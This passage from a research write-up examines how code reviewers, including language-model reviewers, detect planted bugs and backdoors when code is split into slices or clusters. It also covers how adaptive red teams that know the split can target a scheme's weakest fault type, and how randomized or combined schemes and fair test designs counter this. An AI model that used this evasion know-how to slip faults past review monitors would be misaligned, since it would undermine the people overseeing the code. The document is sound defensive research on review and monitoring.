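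When the models worked as agents in Claude Code, they made far fewer comments. Claude Sonnet 4.5's comments were correct 40% of the time, compared with 9% when it saw only the change, but its detection rate fell from 43% to between 10% and 14%, depending on which published figure is correct. The drop was smaller for issues that depend on the repository than for those visible in the changed lines. The agent seems to have commented more selectively, so these rates don't measure how many issues it would have found at the same number of false alarms.

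### Why the results differ

These studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because much of the difference comes from the faults they tested. When a model can suspect the vulnerability from the function alone, as in most of Lira's cases, extra code helps little and may distract it. In *Antaeus*, the functions usually looked harmless by themselves, and adding context raised Opus 4.7's average from 7.3 detections to 17.3.

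Model strength also matters but can't be the whole explanation. The two GPT models in Lira's experiment declined the most when given extra code, while Claude Haiku 4.5 barely changed. But Opus 4.7, a much stronger model, benefited greatly from context in Antaeus. A strong model may be better at ignoring irrelevant code, but it can't infer a project's permission rules from a function that doesn't refer to them.

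The effect of the choice of context is harder to separate from that of other factors. Lira and Antaeus both added callees but got opposite results. When Antaeus left out the repository summary but kept the callees and definitions, Opus 4.7's total fell from 20 vulnerabilities to 11. When it kept the summary but left out the local code, the total was 13. Opus 4.7 therefore found more with both kinds of context than with either alone, but Antaeus didn't test Lira's vulnerabilities, so it is unknown whether a summary would have prevented the losses in Lira.

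Repairing bugs may require yet another mix of context. In *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair*, Sepidband, Pham and Hemmati (2026) found that adding relevant files helped a model already given the bug's location, while adding slices often hurt performance.

CPRVul made some of its largest gains on access-control flaws, which also made up much of Antaeus's test, but DREA did worst on them, with at most 20% of pairs correct in one such group. DREA's groups are small, and it reports how often the system succeeded on each type but not how much the search improved on using the function alone. The search could have helped with these flaws and still left most of them unsolved.

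Recording what each agent reads would help explain why it missed a fault. If the agent opened every line of the fault's evidence span, it failed to recognize the evidence. If it never opened one of the files containing that evidence, it failed to search far enough. The experimenter could also calculate co-visibility after the run, as long as the record shows whether the evidence was still in the model's input when it made its decision. For fixed units, a tool can calculate co-visibility before the run.

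### No direct test of clusters with models

Searches of the preprint literature found no experiment that gave language models clusters of files or functions to review and measured how many faults the models found. *AI-Based Software Vulnerability Detection* (2025), a review of the field, suggests that larger units have received little attention. It counts 59 papers on detecting vulnerabilities in single functions, 23 on slices or other snippets, one on files, and three on other units, a category that includes components and groups of functions.

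Some tools use clusters or modules to guide a model. *Codebase-Memory* (2026) groups functions by applying the Louvain method to the calls between them, and gives an agent the groups as an overview of the codebase. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) uses a map of modules and the calls between them to decide where to look for flaws similar to a known one. In both cases, the model can still open code outside these groups.

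Results from agents can't show whether reviewers who see only one group of code, chosen by a clustering tool, would still detect inserted bugs and backdoors. An agent chooses each file after reading the last one, while a clustering tool fixes the groups before any reviewer suspects a problem. The experiments in which people reviewed automatically grouped changes can't show this either, because those reviewers could still see the other groups.

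A direct test would give each cluster to a fresh model call and compare the results with whole-file review of the same planted faults. It should also include random groups of files matched to the clusters in size. If the clusters did no better than these groups, any advantage over single files would come from showing the model more code at once rather than from the clustering.

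## Red teams that know how the code will be split

The faults in the experiments so far either occurred naturally or were planted by someone who did not consider how reviewers would divide the code. A real attacker, such as an employee planting a backdoor, may know that the security team reviews slices and which tool makes them. A red team plays the attacker in a test, and an adaptive red team plants its faults knowing which decomposition scheme the reviewers will use. If reviewers detect fewer of its faults than of randomly placed ones, tests with random faults overstate how safe the scheme is against an informed attacker.

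### Average and worst-case detection

In a hypothetical example, a test contains equal numbers of two types of fault. Reviewers who see slices catch 70% of type 1 and 20% of type 2, while reviewers who see clusters catch 30% and 60%. Both schemes catch 45% overall, so they look equally good. But an author who knows that the reviewers use slices can choose to plant only type 2 faults, and the detection rate drops to 20%.

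Let D(s, t) be the detection rate under scheme s for faults of type t, and let wₜ be the share of the test's faults that are of type t. The average A and the worst case W are

A(s) = Σ wₜ D(s, t)

W(s) = minimum over t of D(s, t)

The average overstates detection by A(s) − W(s) against an author who always picks the worst type of fault. This difference is 25 points for slicing and 15 for clustering. Changing the mix of faults changes the average but not the worst case, as long as the test still includes the worst type.

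An experiment on railway signaling software gives a real example of the same pattern. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, report results from 27 students who checked code and 36 who tested it by running it. The two programs contained 16 seeded faults, four of them in code that handled the routes of trains:

| Faults | Found by checking | Found by testing |
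|---|---|---|
| The four route faults | 30% | 71% |
| The other twelve | 67% | 45% |
| All sixteen | 57% | 52% |

Checking does better on average, but testing does better in the worst case (45% against 30%). A team worried about ordinary mistakes might choose checking, while one worried about an informed saboteur might choose testing.

The worst-case detection rate is harder to measure than the average, because the lowest of several noisy measurements is usually below the true worst-case rate. Suppose a test has ten types of fault, with ten faults of each, and reviewers have a 45% chance of catching each fault. The lowest of the ten measured rates will average only about 22%, even though every type is equally hard to catch. The experimenter should therefore use one set of faults to identify the type with the lowest detection rate and another set to measure that rate.

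A test can also overestimate worst-case detection, because the red team may fail to find the type of fault that the scheme handles worst. A more skilled or patient team might do better. Even with no measurement noise, the detection rate against one red team is only an upper limit on the worst-case detection rate.

### What the red team knows

The result depends on how much the red team knows, so the experimenter should fix this in advance. Four levels cover most situations:

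| Level | What the red team receives | Who might know this much |
|---|---|---|
| None | The code, but nothing about how reviewers will see it | A new outside contributor |
| Type of scheme | The fact that reviewers will see slices, for example | Someone who has read the team's review policy |
| Exact units | A list of the code in every review unit | An employee who can run the same tool |
| Feedback | The exact units and the results of earlier reviews | A regular contributor who has seen many reviews |

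The gap between the second and third levels may be small in practice. Many slicing and clustering tools give the same output every time, so anyone with the code, the tool and its settings can work out the units. Planting a fault can change the units by adding or removing dependences, so the experimenter needs to say whether the red team sees only the units of the original code or can run the tool again after each edit.

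Red teams can also differ in how much feedback they get. A team learns much less from being told only whether reviewers accepted a change than from reading their comments, and it learns more from fifty rounds than from one. An attacker could get feedback without knowing how the code will be split, so an experimenter with enough inserted faults could test the effects of feedback and of that knowledge separately.

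*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026), which studies how the text accompanying a code change can influence model reviewers, is a good example of stating an attacker's limits. The attacker controls the code and its description, but doesn't know which model will review them, can't see that model's instructions and never learns its verdicts. Readers can therefore tell that the results don't cover an attacker who learns from earlier reviews.

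### Choosing a scheme in secret

A team can make knowledge of the schemes less useful by choosing between them at random. If it uses slicing with probability p and clustering otherwise, its chance of catching each type in the invented example is

Type 1: 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

Type 2: 0.2p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 − 0.4p

These are both 45% when p = 3/8. The author then gains nothing by choosing one type over the other, so the worst case rises to 45% without any extra reviewing. A fair coin would give 50% for type 1 and 40% for type 2, which is slightly worse against an informed author but still better than always using one scheme.

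The team can announce the probability, but it must keep each choice secret until the author can no longer change the code. An author who learned the choice before then would plant type 2 when the team chose slicing and type 1 when it chose clustering. Detection would then average 3/8 × 20% + 5/8 × 30%, or about 26%, which is worse than always using clustering.

Economists and mathematicians study similar problems as inspection games. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyzes an inspector who has only a few visits to spread over many periods and a possible violator who can count the visits so far. The inspector chooses when to visit at random, and does better if they can commit to a strategy in advance. For code review, commitment means that the team must follow the random draw even when the other scheme would be more convenient.

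### Using both schemes

A team with twice the budget can review everything under both schemes. If their misses are independent within each type, type 1 escapes both reviews with probability 0.3 × 0.7, or 21%, and type 2 with probability 0.8 × 0.4, or 32%. The combined detection rates are therefore 79% and 68%. The fair comparison is with other ways of spending the same double budget:

| Review method | Type 1 | Type 2 | Average | Worst case | Cost |
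|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slicing | 70% | 20% | 45% | 20% | 1 |
| Clustering | 30% | 60% | 45% | 30% | 1 |
| Secret choice, slicing with probability 3/8 | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% | 1 |
| Slicing twice | 91% | 36% | 63.5% | 36% | 2 |
| Clustering twice | 51% | 84% | 67.5% | 51% | 2 |
| Both schemes | 79% | 68% | 73.5% | 68% | 2 |

Reviewing the code under both schemes gives a much better worst case than reviewing it twice under either one, and it doesn't depend on secrecy. Two separate secret draws would in theory do slightly better, catching about 70% of each type, but they will often pick the same scheme, and a second review under the same scheme is likely to miss many of the same faults.

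These figures change if the misses are correlated. Clustering misses 40% of type 2 faults. If slicing misses all of those too, the combined rate stays at 60%. If the misses overlap as little as possible, the combined rate is 80%. For type 1, the combined rate could be between 70% and 100%. The worst case for using both schemes is therefore between 60% and 80%, and knowing each scheme's detection rate separately isn't enough to narrow that range.

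Littlewood and colleagues explain why misses tend to overlap. Let a be the chance that the first method misses a particular fault and b the chance that the second does. Both vary from fault to fault. If the methods work independently on any one fault, the share of all faults that both miss is

average of (a × b) = (average a) × (average b) + covariance of a and b

The covariance is positive when the faults that are hard for one method also tend to be hard for the other. Using the same method twice makes a and b identical, so the covariance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every fault is equally hard for that method to find. Two different methods can have a negative covariance if each is good at finding the faults the other misses.

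In the railway experiment, two rounds of checking would leave about 24% of the faults undetected, two rounds of testing would leave 31%, and one round of each would leave 19%. Littlewood and colleagues calculated these figures from the separate detection rates, assuming that the methods work independently on each fault. The covariance between the two methods was slightly positive in one program and negative in the other, so two schemes that complement each other in one codebase may not do so in the next.

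Model reviewers also miss some of the same vulnerabilities. In *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), AI agents planted 1,088 working vulnerabilities in 14 software libraries, and three other agents reviewed the changes. The reviewers missed 14%, 11% and 9% of the vulnerabilities. If their misses had been independent, all three would have missed only one or two in common, but they missed 28. GPT-6-Sol caught 91% overall but only 69% of those that Claude Sonnet 5 had missed. A second reviewer was still very useful, though less so than its overall detection rate suggests.

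Those agents used different models and tools, not different decomposition schemes. Lu's models found different faults when given different amounts of context, so two schemes may complement each other. Only testing both on the same faults can show how much their misses overlap.

Extra reviews can also produce false alarms. In *Multi-Agent Coordinated Method-Level Refactoring of Rust Code* (2026), a panel of model reviewers caught all six faulty changes but rejected two of the six correct ones. A single specialist caught the same six, rejected no correct changes and used half as many model calls. Twelve changes are far too few to show that panels are worse in general.

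### A fair test

A fair test needs someone outside both the red team and the reviewers to set the rules, check the faults and keep the answer key.

In a review experiment, the red team and the reviewers should each keep the same budget at every level of red-team knowledge. The red team's budget, in hours or tokens, should include the time it spends studying the units. Otherwise, a team that receives the exact units and an extra week might do better just because of the extra week. AIxCC, the competition for automated security systems, gave every finalist $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for model use, according to *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, a 2026 analysis of the competition's design.

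The third party then confirms that each fault works and records its evidence span as it would for any other spanning fault. Yang and colleagues used a program outside both agents to run each attacker's triggering input on the original code, the altered code and the code after review. They finalized each attack before review began, so all three reviewers faced the same attacks and an attacker couldn't replace one that didn't work. Of 1,470 planned attacks, 382 failed the program's check or produced nothing to check, and they counted these as losses for the attacker.

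Counting failed attempts matters because a red team that knows more about the split may try faults that are harder to get working. Suppose a team with no knowledge of the split makes 100 attempts, 90 of them work, and reviewers catch half of those. Another team knows the exact units, but only 50 of its 100 attempts work, and reviewers catch 30% of those. Reviewers catch a smaller share of the second team's working faults (30% instead of 50%), but fewer of its faults escape (35 instead of 45). The experimenter should report both the detection rate for working faults and the share of all attempts that end in an undetected working fault.

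The test also needs clean controls, and the red team should write some of them so that reviewers can't identify the faulty changes by who wrote them. Yang and colleagues didn't measure how often their reviewers rejected harmless changes, so excessive suspicion could explain part of the high detection rate. Reviewers may also reject a faulty change for reasons unrelated to the planted fault. In *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026), a reviewing agent blocked each of three vulnerable changes at least once without ever identifying the vulnerabilities in them. The test should therefore score the reviewer's explanation separately from the decision to reject.

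The final score should come from a fresh set of faults, preferably in code that neither side has practiced on. After several rounds of feedback, the red team and particular reviewers may have learned each other's habits, much as developers can tune a tool to LAVA-M. AIxCC held three unscored practice rounds with separate challenges before the scored final. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how a US government program that tested ways to find backdoors inside AI models withheld its test data from the competing teams. In a review experiment, both sides should settle on their methods before the final round and receive no results until it ends.

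The experimenter should report results separately for each level of knowledge. Each red team should work at only one level, assigned at random, because a team that has seen the exact units can't forget them. The faults will then differ between levels, so the comparison loses the advantage of a paired design. To have an 80% chance of finding a fall in the detection rate from 45% to 30%, the experimenter would need about 160 faults at each level, and more if each team's faults resemble one another.

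Within a level, the comparison between schemes can still be paired if reviewers see every fault under both. Faults written with slicing in mind should also go to reviewers who see clusters, and faults written with clustering in mind should also go to reviewers who see slices. If reviewers catch few of the slicing team's faults in slices but many in clusters, the team probably exploited a weakness specific to slicing. If they catch few under either scheme, the faults may be hard to recognize however the code is split.

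### The nearest evidence: Lily

No published study seems to have varied how much the people inserting faults know about how the code will be split for review. The nearest evidence comes from Lily, the tool that looks for backdoors by comparing how two versions of a program behave. Kokkonis and colleagues considered five ways an informed attacker might try to evade it and measured the effect of one in detail. They assumed that the attacker had already contaminated Lily's baseline, the record of behavior it treats as normal, without anyone noticing.

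They also tested a hardened mode, which builds the baseline more cautiously by leaving out saved inputs on which the old and new versions behave differently:

| | Single commits | Whole releases |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors caught, standard mode, sound baseline | 90% | 83% |
| Backdoors caught, standard mode, contaminated baseline | 54% | 46% |
| Backdoors caught, hardened mode, contaminated baseline | 90% | 84% |
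| False alarms in the same experiment, standard mode | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| False alarms in the same experiment, hardened mode | 2.5% | 18% |

The hardened mode restored detection completely, but it raised about twelve times as many false alarms on commits and five times as many on releases.

With a contaminated baseline, the standard mode still caught three of the 13 backdoored commits in all 20 runs, but it never caught four others, so an attacker who could choose among these programs would do much better than the 54% average suggests. The hardened mode caught every backdoor at least once.

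To limit false alarms, Kokkonis and colleagues suggest using the hardened mode on a random sample of changes. If a team used it on a fifth of commits, chosen in secret, and the standard mode on the rest, average detection would be about 61% and false alarms would stay below 1%. But the team would have at most about a one in five chance of catching each of the four backdoors that the standard mode never caught. A small random sample may deter an attacker who fears exposure, but it protects less than using the hardened mode on every change.

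This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge, because the simulated attacker had also changed the baseline. An attacker who had the same knowledge but failed to change the baseline would have gained much less. Lily also runs the whole program, so there were no slices or clusters for the attacker to know about.

Other studies have varied what reviewers see while keeping the attacks the same. Yang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 review 143 attacks twice. It caught 80% when it saw a project's full set of recent changes, and 90% when it saw only the changes that the attacker had edited and later ones that depended on them. A real team couldn't make that selection, because it wouldn't know which changes the attacker had edited. The attackers knew the same things in both conditions and never saw the reviewers' instructions. *PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) likewise showed model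 reviewers the same 208 attacks in different arrangements, without varying what the attackers knew about the review.

Research on slicing has the same gap. *Taint-Based Code Slicing for LLMs-based Malicious NPM Package Detection* (2025) reports that a model reading slices correctly classified 87% of JavaScript packages as malicious or harmless. The malicious packages came from an existing collection, so they weren't written to evade this detector. The paper leaves resistance to deliberate evasion for future work.
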